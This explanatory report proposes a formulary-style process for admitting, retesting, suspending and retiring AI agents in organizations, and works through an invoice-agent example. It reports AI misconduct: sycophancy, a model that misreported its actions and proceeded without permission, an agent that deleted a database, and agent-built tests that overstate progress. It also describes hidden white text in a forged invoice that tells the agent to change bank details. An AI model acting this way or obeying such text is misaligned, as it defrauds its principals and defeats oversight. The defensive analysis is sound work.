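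Their main example is an update to ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI's checks missed the problem, but users complained online that the chatbot had become sycophantic, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after the complaints began. Dai and colleagues point out that public complaints worked because the fault affected almost everyone and made for entertaining posts. A fault that affects a few clients of one bank won't spread on social media. They also describe a hospital system that collected staff reports about an AI tool for writing up doctors' notes. Reports there could reveal a narrow weakness, such as errors with medicines that patients must take on a schedule.

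Public databases of AI incidents already exist. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions about any AI system, and a monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, gathers news stories. A committee can learn a lot from a well-documented case. After reading the PocketOS entry, for instance, a careful reviewer would look for stray access tokens. But Dai and colleagues note that these collections consist mostly of news events, so nobody can use them to calculate how often a product fails. That would require reports about one product and a count of how many times people used it.

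The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, argues for a government system for reporting adverse events because testing before release can't anticipate every harm. But the report focuses on the most advanced general-purpose models, and many of an agent's failures come from the tools and permissions that a customer has added. Organizations would still need to share reports of those failures among themselves.

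It is uncertain whether organizations would share such reports. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals had reported only five of the 15 recorded events that they were required to report to outside authorities. A bank has even less reason to disclose voluntarily that its agent sent a client's statement to a stranger. Joyce and colleagues suggest legal protection for organizations that share such reports. They also point to an American College of Radiology registry that avoids part of the problem by automatically collecting results from hospitals' AI tools.

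Banks could start smaller, with a group that uses the same supplier. Each bank would report the model version, the tools and permissions involved, what went wrong, and how many tasks the agent completed that month, leaving out clients' names. The others need the version, tools and permissions to tell whether their own agents have the same fault. The task count would let them compare failure rates, since five reports from a large bank may reflect a lower rate than two from a small one. The group should keep the records itself because the supplier has a commercial interest in what they show.

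## Handling new versions, suspension and removal

A listed drug keeps the same active ingredient year after year, and most of the changes a hospital has to manage are external, such as a cheaper copy or a manufacturer's shortage. An AI agent can itself change after admission, sometimes without the organization's knowledge, so its entry on the list can be out of date within weeks.

### Generics, biosimilars and interchange

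Hospitals give a new product less review the closer it is to one already on the list. Most generics go through without committee review, but some drugs have a narrow therapeutic range, meaning a small difference in dose can make them toxic or ineffective. For these drugs, Ciccarello and colleagues suggest that experts or the committee consider examining the bioequivalence data before the pharmacy substitutes the generic.

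A *biosimilar* is a near copy of a biological drug, such as an antibody. The FDA has found no clinically meaningful difference between it and the original, but the two aren't generic equivalents, so the committee should decide whether to list it. Reviewers look at studies of patients who switched and check which uses the FDA has approved, since these can differ between biosimilars of the same drug. A hospital that lists both the original and the biosimilar has to set up its ordering system carefully so that patients get the intended one.

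Because therapeutic interchange swaps drugs that differ chemically, it needs a written protocol that the committee has approved in advance.

For agents, the closest thing to a generic drug is the same model bought through a different cloud provider. A new version of a model is more like a biosimilar, except that no regulator has checked whether the differences matter, so the organization has to find that out itself.

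### Delisting and shortages

At UCSF, staff can propose removing a drug that is no longer available, no longer used or no longer standard care. They fill in the same short template used for small changes to a listing, giving the evidence and the exact action they want. If there is agreement at a preliminary meeting, the proposal goes on the consent agenda, and the requester learns the result within 10 days of the vote. Removal should be this easy, because a long procedure would leave outdated drugs on the list.

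Some drugs are removed after a class review shows that a newer drug has superseded them. Ciccarello and colleagues point out that the hospital may then have to remove the old drug from its treatment guidelines too. Otherwise the guidelines would recommend a drug that the formulary no longer includes.

A shortage can make a drug unavailable even when the hospital has not decided to remove it. The committee then names alternatives and restricts who may receive the remaining stock, and the IT staff build both decisions into the ordering system.

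### How quickly one supplier changes its models

Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, as it stood in early December 2026, lists 16 active models, each with an earliest possible retirement date that appears to be one year after release. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026 and will not retire it before April 16, 2027. If this pattern holds, Anthropic released 15 of the 16 models in 2026, including five in the Opus line. Staff could easily confuse names such as Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 when selecting a model.

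Anthropic also retired eight models in 2026. It promises at least 60 days' notice, and every notice since December 2025 has given between 60 and 62 days. Once a model is retired, requests to it fail. A committee that meets monthly would meet about twice during the notice period. The bank team that produces 40 deal summaries a week would need seven or eight weeks just to run 300 live trials of a replacement.

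A new version can also remove settings. In October 2026 Anthropic released a version of its programming interface without "temperature" and two related settings, which control how much a model's answers vary. A bank that had set a low temperature to get consistent summaries would need another method when it moved to that version. Anthropic suggests using the agent's instructions.

A newer model may also do the work better but follow rules less reliably. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was less prone to laziness than its predecessor but sometimes misreported what it had done and continued without asking the user's permission.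 OpenAI found these problems before any customer had the model. An organization that tests only the quality of an agent's work could miss a similar change in a model that is released.

### An update that Anthropic reversed

In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

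| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default "reasoning effort", to reduce delays | March 4 | April 7 | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions; a bug made this happen at every turn | March 26 | April 10 | The agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| An instruction to keep answers short | April 16 | April 20 | A 3 percent drop on one evaluation |

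None of these changes altered the underlying model, so an organization that recorded only the model's name would not have seen them in its records. The problems affected agents that customers had built with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a software toolkit, but not requests that customers sent directly to the model through the programming interface.

The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own staff, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The short-answer instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, and the drop showed up only in a broader set of evaluations. Anthropic says users' reports allowed it to find the problems, though at first it could not tell those reports from ordinary complaints. It has since promised broader tests and more gradual releases. Customers still need their own checks, because a supplier can't test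 its product on every customer's work.

### Change control plans for AI medical devices

Manufacturers of AI medical devices want to retrain their models as new data arrive, but a change that could significantly affect safety normally requires a new application to the FDA. A law of December 2022 lets them ask for approval of future changes in advance, through a *predetermined change control plan*. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should contain, and FDA's August 2025 version keeps the same three parts:

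- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for developing, testing and installing the changes, with pass marks set beforehand
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together

The FDA recommends that a plan cover a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining on more data or accepting images from another make of scanner. The device's intended use must stay the same. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software to reduce false alarms if it still detects emergencies about as well as the original. The retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer must submit a new application to the FDA before advertising this ability, because the plan included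 no method for testing predictions.

The manufacturer compares each new version with both the original and the previous one. If it compared only with the previous one, and each update was allowed to lose one percentage point of accuracy, the fifth update could be five points worse than the device the FDA reviewed. The manufacturer must also keep the test data separate from development. If a version fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it records the result and does not install the update. The FDA also asks manufacturers to consider whether users can decline an update and whether there is a plan to return to an earlier version.

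This arrangement depends on a manufacturer that knows what its device is for and a regulator that can enforce the plan. The supplier of a general-purpose model doesn't know that a bank uses the model to summarize deals, so it can't set a pass mark for that task. The bank has to write the test itself and rely on its contract for enforcement.

### A rule for re-review

Under the rule below, most changes need only a fixed retest, which the coordinator can run without a meeting. If every change went back to the committee, it would have no time for new requests.

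| Change | What it requires | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New screen layout or price | Nothing; the coordinator updates the entry | The agent's abilities are the same |
| Removal of a permission to act, or a lower spending limit | Nothing; the coordinator informs the committee | The agent can do less damage than before |
| Security fix | Immediate installation, then a fixed retest | Waiting would leave a known weakness open |
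| Same model through another cloud provider | Fixed retest and a check of data terms and retirement date | The model is the same, but the terms and software around it may differ |
| New instructions or default settings | Fixed retest | A short instruction was enough to make Claude Code worse |
| Loss or replacement of a data source | Fixed retest | The agent may guess at what it can no longer look up |
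| New model version, tiers 1 to 3 | Fixed retest | A person reads the drafts, or staff can undo the changes |
| New model version, tiers 4 and 5 | Fixed retest and a new decision | Mistakes may be impossible to undo |
| New tool, permission or type of data | New decision | The agent could do damage that nobody has assessed |
| New task in tiers 3 to 5, or one that affects someone's job, money, health or rights | New decision | The earlier tests don't cover it |
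| Fewer human approvals | New decision | The committee relied on those approvals |
| A model from another supplier, or new data terms | New decision | Confidential data may go somewhere the committee never considered |

The organization can keep using one model version until shortly before that version retires, which for recent Anthropic models means about one decision a year. If it adopted all five Opus models in a year, making a new decision for each would be too much work. An agent that updates itself automatically can't be kept on one version, so it is a poor choice for tier 4.

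The fixed retest uses the same cases and pass marks as the admission test, plus some recent cases. Following the FDA, the coordinator should compare the new version with both the admitted version and the one in current use, or with their saved results if a version is no longer available. The test should include attempts to make the agent exceed its permissions and should check whether the agent's account of its actions matches the log. The team that writes the agent's instructions should not see the cases, because it may adjust the instructions until the agent passes, and the result would then be a poor guide to how the agent handles other work.

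Retests can miss a small decline. Suppose the old version handles 90 percent of cases correctly and the new one 87 percent. If each is tested on 300 cases, the new version will score at least as well as the old one about 14 percent of the time. The bank would need roughly 1,400 cases for each version to have an 80 percent chance of confirming the drop. The retest should therefore concentrate on serious errors and leave small declines to the monitoring plan.

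The rule also works only if the organization knows that something has changed. Running the same 20 cases every week and comparing the results with earlier ones can reveal some changes that a supplier hasn't announced.

### What to put in the contract

An organization can copy several parts of the FDA's approach into its contract with a supplier:

- The supplier keeps the admitted version available for at least a year and gives 90 days' notice before retiring it.
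- During the notice period, it offers the old and new versions side by side for testing.
- It announces changes to built-in instructions, default settings and tools, as well as to the model.
- New tools stay off until the customer turns them on.
- The customer may decline any update except a security fix, and may return to the previous version for 30 days after an update.
- The supplier reports serious failures and identifies the versions affected.

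A large bank may get most of these terms, but a small company will usually have to accept the supplier's standard ones. Suppliers can also fairly object that maintaining old versions takes computing capacity, which is why Anthropic retires its models.

A customer that can't get these terms can build its agent directly on the programming interface, with its own instructions and settings. This would have avoided all three Claude Code problems, but the customer has to maintain more software itself. Alternatively, it can restrict automatically updated agents to tiers 1 and 2, where they can only write drafts.

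### Suspending an agent

More people should be able to suspend an agent than to restart it, because a mistaken suspension usually loses a few hours of work, while a mistaken restart can repeat the harm. At the bank, the agent's owner, the owner's deputy, the coordinator and the security staff on call should each be able to suspend it alone. Any employee who uses the agent should be able to stop a task and ask one of these people to suspend the agent. The agent should restart only after the owner and the coordinator agree on what went wrong. If the fix changes the agent, the re-review rule applies.

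How fast a suspension must take effect depends on how much the agent does in the meantime. The bank's client email agent sends 30,000 replies a year, or about 120 each working day. If a suspension takes ten minutes, two or three more replies go out. If it takes until the next morning, over a hundred could go out. A reasonable limit is ten minutes for tier 4, an hour for tier 3 and the end of the working day for tiers 1 and 2. Even the ten-minute limit would not have helped PocketOS, whose agent deleted the database in nine seconds. A tier 4 agent should not run at night unless someone who can stop it is awake.

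The bank should suspend an agent by disabling its account and canceling its access tokens. An instruction to stop is less reliable because the agent may not read it until it has finished a long task. The security team should rehearse a suspension before the agent starts work and twice a year afterward, to find any forgotten tokens that could keep the agent running.

Suspending an agent immediately can cause trouble. If an agent is moving 40 meetings out of a building that is about to close and someone disables its account after 25, the other 15 groups will turn up at locked doors. The suspension plan therefore needs two kinds of stop. In an emergency, such as a leak of client data, staff cut off access immediately and deal with the unfinished work by hand. When the problem is less serious, the agent finishes the tasks it has begun but accepts no new ones.

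In both cases, someone uses the log to sort the tasks into finished, half-finished and not started, and assigns the last two groups to employees. They also cancel anything the agent has scheduled, such as a delayed email, which might otherwise go out during the suspension. Before anyone changes the agent, the security team saves a copy of its instructions, settings and logs so that it can investigate the cause.

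### Working without the agent

Going back to the old method gets harder the longer staff have relied on the agent. Hashimoto and colleagues warn of "deskilling", in which surgeons who lean too heavily on AI come to carry out its recommendations passively. In an office, the problem may simply be that the people who used to do the job have left.

The deal-summary agent would be easy to replace for a while, since an analyst can do its work in two hours a week. Replacing the email agent would be harder, because if an employee needs six minutes to write a reply, 120 replies a day take 12 hours, and the bank may no longer have one and a half people to spare. Its fallback plan should specify which emails to answer first, such as those about stolen cards, and what to tell clients whose answers will be late.

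Another approved agent can take over if the committee has already tested it for the task, as with a drug on the interchange list. But two agents from different vendors may run on the same model, and both will stop if that model becomes unavailable, so at least one substitute for each important agent should use a model from another supplier.

The bank can test its plan by having the team work without the agent for one day every three months. This takes some staff time, but it keeps the skills and written procedures current and shows which steps nobody remembers.

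### When a supplier withdraws a model

A model's retirement resembles a drug shortage, except that no stock is left to ration. A hospital with 50 vials can save them for the patients who need them most, but a bank that uses a model on the supplier's computers loses access for every use on the same day. The bank can keep its own copy only if the developer lets customers download the model.

The notice may not reach the people who need it. Anthropic emails customers who use the model directly through its own interface and tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, sets its own dates. Many other organizations use the model through another company's product. The automation platform Make warned its customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date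 unless they chose another model. Customers who missed the warning would have learned of the change when their workflows failed.

Staff can see when a request fails, but if a product switches to a new model by itself, the work continues and staff may not realize that the agent is now an untested configuration. Failure is therefore safer for a tier 4 agent. After a failure, though, someone under pressure may type in the name of any model that works. The bank should send any request to change the model through its urgent exception path and require the fixed retest as soon as possible.

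With 60 days' notice, a workable timetable would be:

1. In the first week, the coordinator finds every agent that uses the model. Anthropic's usage records list requests by access key, so this is quick if each agent has its own key.
2. By the end of the fourth week, the coordinator has retested the agents on a replacement, starting with those that would be hardest to do without.
3. By the end of the sixth week, the committee has made any new decisions and the agents have switched.
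4. For the remaining two weeks or so, the bank can still go back to the old model if the new one causes problems.

Many teams will be tempted to wait until the last day to switch models. They would then be unable to switch back, because the old model would no longer be available.

The supplier's recommended replacement is a reasonable starting point, but it can change. Make's notice recommended replacing Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.6, but by December Anthropic's list recommended Sonnet 5.5. An organization that migrates should check how long the replacement will remain available, or it may have to repeat the work within months.

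### Taking an agent off the list

UCSF can remove a drug from its formulary when it is unavailable, nobody uses it, or something better has replaced it. These grounds also suit agents, but an organization should add two more: repeated serious errors and a supplier's refusal to give notice of changes. Hashimoto and colleagues argue that a hospital that fails to install necessary updates, or keeps using an AI system that performs badly, could breach its legal duty to provide safe equipment.

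Disuse is a stronger reason for removing an agent than for removing a drug, because an unused agent may still have a working account that an attacker could take over. Each entry should therefore expire after a year unless the owner renews it. The coordinator should send a reminder two months beforehand, so that an agent people depend on doesn't stop because its owner was on vacation. The committee should also hold its class reviews every year and remove agents that no longer add anything.

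To remove an agent, the organization has to take it off the list, close its account, cancel its tokens and scheduled tasks, and ask the vendor to delete any data it holds. The organization should keep the logs in case a client later disputes something the agent did. It also has to update written procedures that call for the agent and tell staff what to use instead.

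## A worked example: an invoice agent from request to review

Suppose a furniture manufacturer receives 40,000 supplier invoices a year, about 160 each working day. Before paying one, a clerk compares it with the order and the warehouse's record of the delivery, a check called a *three-way match*. The accounts team wants an AI agent to do this. The example is invented, except for figures from named sources.

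### The request and what the committee admitted

| Field | What the accounts team requested | What the committee admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Requester and owner | Accounts supervisor; finance director answers for the agent's work | The same |
| Task | Match invoices and pay those that agree | Match invoices and prepare payments; pass mismatches to a clerk |
| Present method | Three clerks, at six minutes an invoice | Clerks still handle mismatches |
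| Supplier and version | The vendor's current model | One fixed model version and a saved copy of the instructions |
| Tools and permissions | Read invoices, orders, deliveries and the supplier list; edit the supplier list; create and release payments | Read the same records; create draft payments only |
| Account | The supervisor's | The agent's own |
| Data | Invoices, orders and suppliers' bank details | The same; the vendor may not keep them or train on them |
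| Place and volume | Accounts office; 160 invoices a day | The same, with a limit of 250 a day |
| Human check | Occasional spot checks | A clerk releases every payment |
| Cost | $30,000 a year | The same, plus the clerks' time |
| What it replaces | A scanning program | The same |
| Financial ties | The vendor paid for the supervisor's conference ticket | The supervisor left before the vote |

The committee put the invoice agent in tier 2 because it only writes drafts and cannot release payments. An agent with permission to release payments belongs in tier 4.

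Microsoft sells an agent with similar limits. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, the agent reads emailed invoices and drafts purchase invoices under its own user identity, and a person must approve each draft. Adding a supplier also needs approval. Microsoft tested the agent on "hundreds of invoice scenarios" but gives no error rate. The agent handles up to 100 emails a day, which might not be enough for this manufacturer.

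The entry fixes the instructions and settings as well as the model because they can matter just as much. In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), AI models built agents for business tasks, including checking supplier invoices against contracts and company policy. Agents built by Claude Opus 5 scored 26, 82 or 97 out of 100 on this task, depending on the software and settings the model used to build them. The score uses the worst of three builds on each invoice, so inconsistency lowers it heavily.

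### Usual error rates in paying invoices

The committee needs to know how often companies pay invoices wrongly without an agent. APQC's *Percentage of total annual number of disbursements processed which are duplicate or erroneous* reports a median of 1.5 percent across 1,686 companies. *Metric of the Month*, a CFO.com column that uses APQC's data, reports a rate of 0.8 percent even for top performers. The column counts duplicates, payments to the wrong supplier and payments of the wrong amount, and the committee adopts the same definition. If each invoice leads to one payment, the median company would make 600 wrong payments a year at this volume, and a top performer would make 320.

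Official figures for US defense contractors look far lower. *Commercial Pay*, a federal report on a payment system that also uses a three-way match, put improper and unexplained payments at 0.04 percent of spending in fiscal 2024. The rate rose to about 0.6 percent in 2025, mostly because of technical rule breaches and invoices that the department deliberately paid only in part. Overpayments were $3.5 million out of $225 billion.

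The department's figures are shares of money, so a wrong payment of $300 barely affects them, whereas APQC counts it the same as a wrong payment of $3 million. The department also gives a second review to payments above $1 million, where a mistake could lose the most money. Its estimates come from samples, and *Department of War*, another page on the same federal site, lists more reliable estimates among the department's plans. The committee therefore uses APQC's figures to judge how often the agent errs.

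### The test on 600 past invoices

The coordinator picked 600 of last year's invoices at random and, for each one, restored the records to their state on the day it arrived. Otherwise the agent would have found the original payment in the ledger and rejected every invoice as a duplicate. Two clerks independently worked out the correct payment for each invoice, because last year's payment might have been wrong.

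The agent made no mistakes, which isn't unusual. *When Agents Fail to Act* (2026) also reports a perfect success rate at reconciling invoices for two models, GPT-4.1 and the much smaller qwen2.5:32b. By the 3/*n* rule, 600 trials without an error put the error rate below about 0.5 percent with 95 percent confidence, which still allows up to 200 wrong payments a year.

The finance director objected that 200 would be fewer than even APQC's top performers make, so the agent should be allowed to pay. The argument is reasonable, but the comparison favors the agent because the test invoices came with complete records, while APQC's companies had to deal with whatever arrived. A clerk's mistakes also tend to be scattered, whereas an agent that misreads one supplier's new invoice layout could do so 300 times before anyone notices. The committee decided to let the agent prepare payments but not release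 them, and to reconsider after three months.

The coordinator also ran a separate set of awkward cases, which don't count toward the 600. In one group, the warehouse corrected delivery records while the agent was working. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that anyone can download on a three-way match, and ten succeeded. Six of those ten failed when a correction to the delivery record arrived partway through. Each model had only one attempt under each condition, so some failures may be due to chance, and the test did not include the strongest commercial models.

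In another group of cases, the payment system gave an unclear reply when the agent saved a draft. An agent that assumes the save worked may leave a supplier unpaid, and one that tries again without checking may create a duplicate. Zhu and colleagues found that in 235 of 310 such cases, across several kinds of task, the models neither successfully checked what had happened nor successfully tried again.

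The team that configured the agent never saw these cases. Srivastava and colleagues found that AI builders' own tests were small, with a median of seven or eight cases, and overstated progress. Claude Opus 4.8's own tests showed an average gain of 16.9 points, while the gain on hidden cases was 3.2. In one invoice build, the score on its own tests rose by 55 points and the score on the hidden cases didn't change.

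### What human approval costs

Approving 40,000 payments at two minutes each takes about 1,330 hours a year. If a clerk costs $45 an hour, that is $60,000, or $1.50 an invoice. The agent still saves time, since the clerks spend 4,000 hours a year on the whole job without it.

Suppose the agent gets a share *p* of invoices wrong, the approver catches a share *c* of those, and each wrong payment costs *L* after the company has recovered what it can. Approving an invoice then saves *pcL* on average, so it is worth doing if

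*pcL* > $1.50.

The table shows the yearly savings if approvers catch four errors in five.

| Invoices the agent gets wrong | Each costs $50 | Each costs $500 | Each costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (200 a year) | $8,000 | $80,000 | $800,000 |
| 0.1% (40 a year) | $1,600 | $16,000 | $160,000 |
| 0.04% (16 a year) | $640 | $6,400 | $64,000 |

Whether approval is worthwhile depends mainly on the cost of a wrong payment. In every row, approval loses money when a wrong payment costs $50 and saves money when it costs $5,000. The error rate matters only in the middle column, where approval breaks even at a rate of about 0.38 percent. Halving the time per approval would change none of these results, but doubling it would change two.

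The company can't use one value of *L* for all invoices, because a wrong payment for a box of screws costs far less than one for a truckload of timber. It should therefore decide separately for small and large invoices, as the US government has long done. GAO's *Payment Processing* (2003), a letter from Congress's audit office, explains that federal agencies could check a random sample of invoices up to $2,500 instead of all of them. An agency first had to show that checking them all would cost more than checking a sample and absorbing the losses from errors the sample missed. The *tolerable error rate* is the highest error rate at which sampling saves money.

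The defense department's payment office had asked to raise the limit to $500,000, and GAO refused. Reviewers had found at least one error in 13.4 percent of the 15,021 invoices they examined, but GAO did not accept the projected savings because it was unclear how the reviewers had chosen those invoices. GAO also observed that the proposed limit seemed to depend on how many invoices the existing staff could check. An agent committee could easily make the same mistake by setting its limit according to how many approvals the clerks have time for.

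The manufacturer handles 24,000 invoices under $500 each year. Approving them all costs $36,000, while checking one in twenty costs $1,800. The $34,200 saved by sampling would cover 68 wrong payments a year, even if the company lost the full $500 each time. The tolerable error rate is therefore about 0.28 percent. The admission test had shown only that the rate was below 0.5 percent, so the committee was right to start with full approval even for small invoices.

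### Results after three months

In its first three months the agent prepared 10,000 payments, and the clerks found errors in four. The estimated error rate is 0.04 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.01 to 0.10 percent. That would mean about 16 errors over a full year, and plausibly from 4 to 41.

The clerks may have missed some errors. At this rate, an approver sees one error in every 2,500 invoices, or one every 83 hours of checking, and few people stay attentive that long. The coordinator should plant some drafts containing errors, as in the bank's monitoring plan, to estimate how many the clerks catch.

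Three of the four errors were among the 6,000 invoices under $500, a rate of 0.05 percent with an interval of 0.01 to 0.15 percent. The upper limit is well below the tolerable 0.28 percent and would reach it only if the clerks were missing about half of all errors. At the upper limit, the agent would make 35 wrong small payments a year, costing at most $17,500, while sampling would save $34,200 in clerks' time. The committee can therefore let the agent release small payments.

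The evidence on larger invoices is less clear. The clerks found one error in 4,000, so the interval for the error rate runs from almost zero to 0.14 percent. If a wrong payment on a larger invoice costs $5,000 on average, approval pays for itself at any error rate above about 0.04 percent, and three months of data aren't enough to show whether the agent's rate is above or below that. The committee keeps approval for these 16,000 invoices because it costs $24,000 a year, which is less than the company could lose on one large order.

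GAO's *Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000) has useful conditions for agencies that pay some invoices first and confirm delivery later. They had to have a good continuing relationship with the supplier, and GAO suggested excluding first-time suppliers and any that had abused the arrangement. The committee borrows from these and adds its own:

- The payment system enforces the $500 limit and a total of $25,000 a day, so the agent can't exceed either by misreading an invoice.
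- The company has paid the supplier for at least a year without a dispute.
- The invoice, order and delivery record agree exactly.
- The payment system holds one small payment in twenty, chosen at random, for a clerk to check.
- Two errors in a quarter's sample bring back full approval.

The last condition reliably detects only a large decline in accuracy. The quarterly sample has 300 payments, so the clerks would find at least two errors in about 80 percent of quarters if the error rate rose to 1 percent, but in only about 21 percent if it rose to 0.28 percent. The accounts team should also compare its records with suppliers' monthly statements, which would reveal duplicate payments outside the sample.

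### The supplier replaces the model

Soon afterward, the vendor announces that it will retire the agent's model in 60 days. The agent is now in tier 4 because it releases small payments, so the re-review rule requires a new decision as well as the fixed retest.

Giving the old error rate partial weight, for instance by counting the 10,000 invoices as 1,000, would mean choosing a fraction with no sound basis. Much of the other evidence is still useful.

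| Earlier evidence | Does it still count? |
|---|---|
| Error rate of 0.04% | No; it describes the old model |
| Mix of invoices, cost of errors and approval time | Yes; these depend on the company |
| Tolerable error rate of 0.28% | Yes, for the same reason |
| How many errors clerks catch | Partly; the new model's errors may be harder to spot |
| Limits in the payment system | Yes, once someone has checked that they still work |
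| The 10,000 approved payments | Yes, as test cases |

The last row is the most useful. Clerks have already approved or corrected all 10,000 payments, so a computer can compare the new model's answers with theirs, and a person needs to review only the disagreements. The company can now run a test more than 16 times as large as the first one with a few hours of work. But if the clerks missed an error and the new model repeats it, the computer will count the answer as correct.

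Suppose the new model makes seven errors on these invoices and the old model made four. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about half the time, so the result isn't a reason to reject the new model. The interval for the new model's error rate is 0.03 to 0.14 percent, still below the tolerable rate.

Because these are old invoices, the committee also wants live evidence before the new model pays anyone. For a month it again requires human approval of every payment, which covers about 2,000 small invoices and costs $3,000 in extra clerk time. If there is at most one error among them, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is about 0.24 percent, and the agent may again release small payments without approval. A model as accurate as the old one would fail this test by chance about a quarter of the time. If the new model fails, the trial continues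 for a second month, with up to five errors allowed across both months.

### A forged invoice

None of these error rates covers fraud. The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP, 2026) surveyed 465 people in corporate finance and found that 76 percent of their organizations experienced attempted or actual payments fraud in 2025. Of those affected, 26 percent named invoice fraud as a source. One respondent described a scammer who took over a supplier's mailbox and sent fake invoices, which went through "all approval steps". The scammer also asked to change the supplier's bank details, and someone entered the change before the treasury team could confirm it.

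Suppose a scammer does this to the manufacturer's timber supplier. The forged invoice is for $80,000 of timber that really arrived, and it includes the real order number. The scammer also adds white text on the white page, instructing the agent to replace the supplier's bank account with a new one. If the scheme worked, the manufacturer would lose more than it would cost to approve every invoice for a year. It might not recover the money. AFP found that, among organizations that experienced fraud, 30 percent recovered more than three quarters of the lost money and 20 percent recovered none.

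Most of the checks in the procedure would miss this invoice. The 600 random test cases included nothing like it. The three-way match would succeed because the order and delivery are genuine. The approving clerk would see the right supplier and amount but not the white text, and would have only two minutes to review the invoice.

The permissions set at admission stop the hidden text from diverting the payment. The accounts team had asked for an agent that could edit the supplier list, and the committee refused. The payment system takes every bank account from that list, so even if the agent acts on the hidden text, the money goes to the real timber supplier, who is owed it. At worst, the company pays the same bill twice and asks for the second payment back.

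The scammer can still email a clerk to request the change. An employee should then call the supplier on a number from the company's own records, and the payment system should block payments to the new account until the employee has made that call. In AFP's survey, 94 percent of organizations made such calls to verify requests to transfer funds. Another respondent's accounts team instead called the number in the fraudulent email to confirm the new bank details. The company lost nothing only because its system failed to update the details and a later wire transfer bounced.

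The security test before admission should include forged invoices like this one. Microsoft tested its agent with malicious invoice content but doesn't give the results in its FAQ, so a customer would have to repeat the test. The manufacturer should add the timber invoice to its fixed retest and pass the new model only if it ignores the hidden text and sends the invoice to a clerk.

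## Where the comparison fails and what other checks are needed

When a hospital committee considers a drug, a regulator has already examined it, its effects depend on chemistry, and each dose is much like the next. Most AI agents have not passed any outside examination. They choose their own steps, read text from strangers, and may exist for only ten minutes. Better request forms and tests don't remove these differences, though a defender of the formulary model has a good reply to some of them.

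### The missing regulator

No American agency decides whether a company may sell an AI agent for general office work. The partial substitutes in late 2026 are promised audits of AI companies, government testing of new models, the European Union's AI Act, and device regulation for some clinical software.

The audits come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed on September 29. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company has since agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum standards for its safety controls in place by January 31, 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and the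 auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls are partly meant "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Customers' security staff share this concern, so a published audit would be useful to them. But the audit would be more like a drug factory inspection than a drug trial. It could show whether a developer monitors its models properly, but not how often a bank's agent would email the wrong client.

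Government testing is even less use to a customer, because so little of it is public. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes a voluntary framework that the White House presented to leading companies in August. A developer can give the government a new model for up to 30 days before release. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but a source told Nolan that neither term has a clear definition. It apparently leaves out models anyone can download. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, so a bank can't find out what officials tested. A model that poses no threat to national security may also be bad at tasks the bank needs, such as reading invoices.

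The EU's AI Act is binding, but its most relevant rules, those for high-risk systems, do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, most of the Act has applied since August 2, 2026. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for most listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

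The Act also sorts AI by its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists sorting job applications, scoring exams and helping decide who gets credit among the high-risk uses. An agent that ranks applicants would therefore count as high-risk, while one that pays suppliers or answers routine client email probably would not, even though it could lose a lot of money.

### Device rules for clinical AI

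The FDA provides a first check on some of the AI that hospitals use. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most were authorized as "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. None of them appears to use generative AI, the kind that powers today's agents.

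The law also excludes a lot of hospital software from device regulation. Administrative software is excluded, so the FDA would not review an agent that handles billing. Software that advises a clinician can be excluded too, if the clinician can check the reasons for the advice. According to National Law Review's summary of the FDA's January 2026 guidance, a product that uses ordinary clinical information, offers options and explains its reasoning is probably exempt, while one that issues urgent directives or hides its logic is not. An agent that orders a test without waiting for a doctor would seem to be regulated. Clinical agents of this kind most need authorization, but the FDA has the least experience with them.

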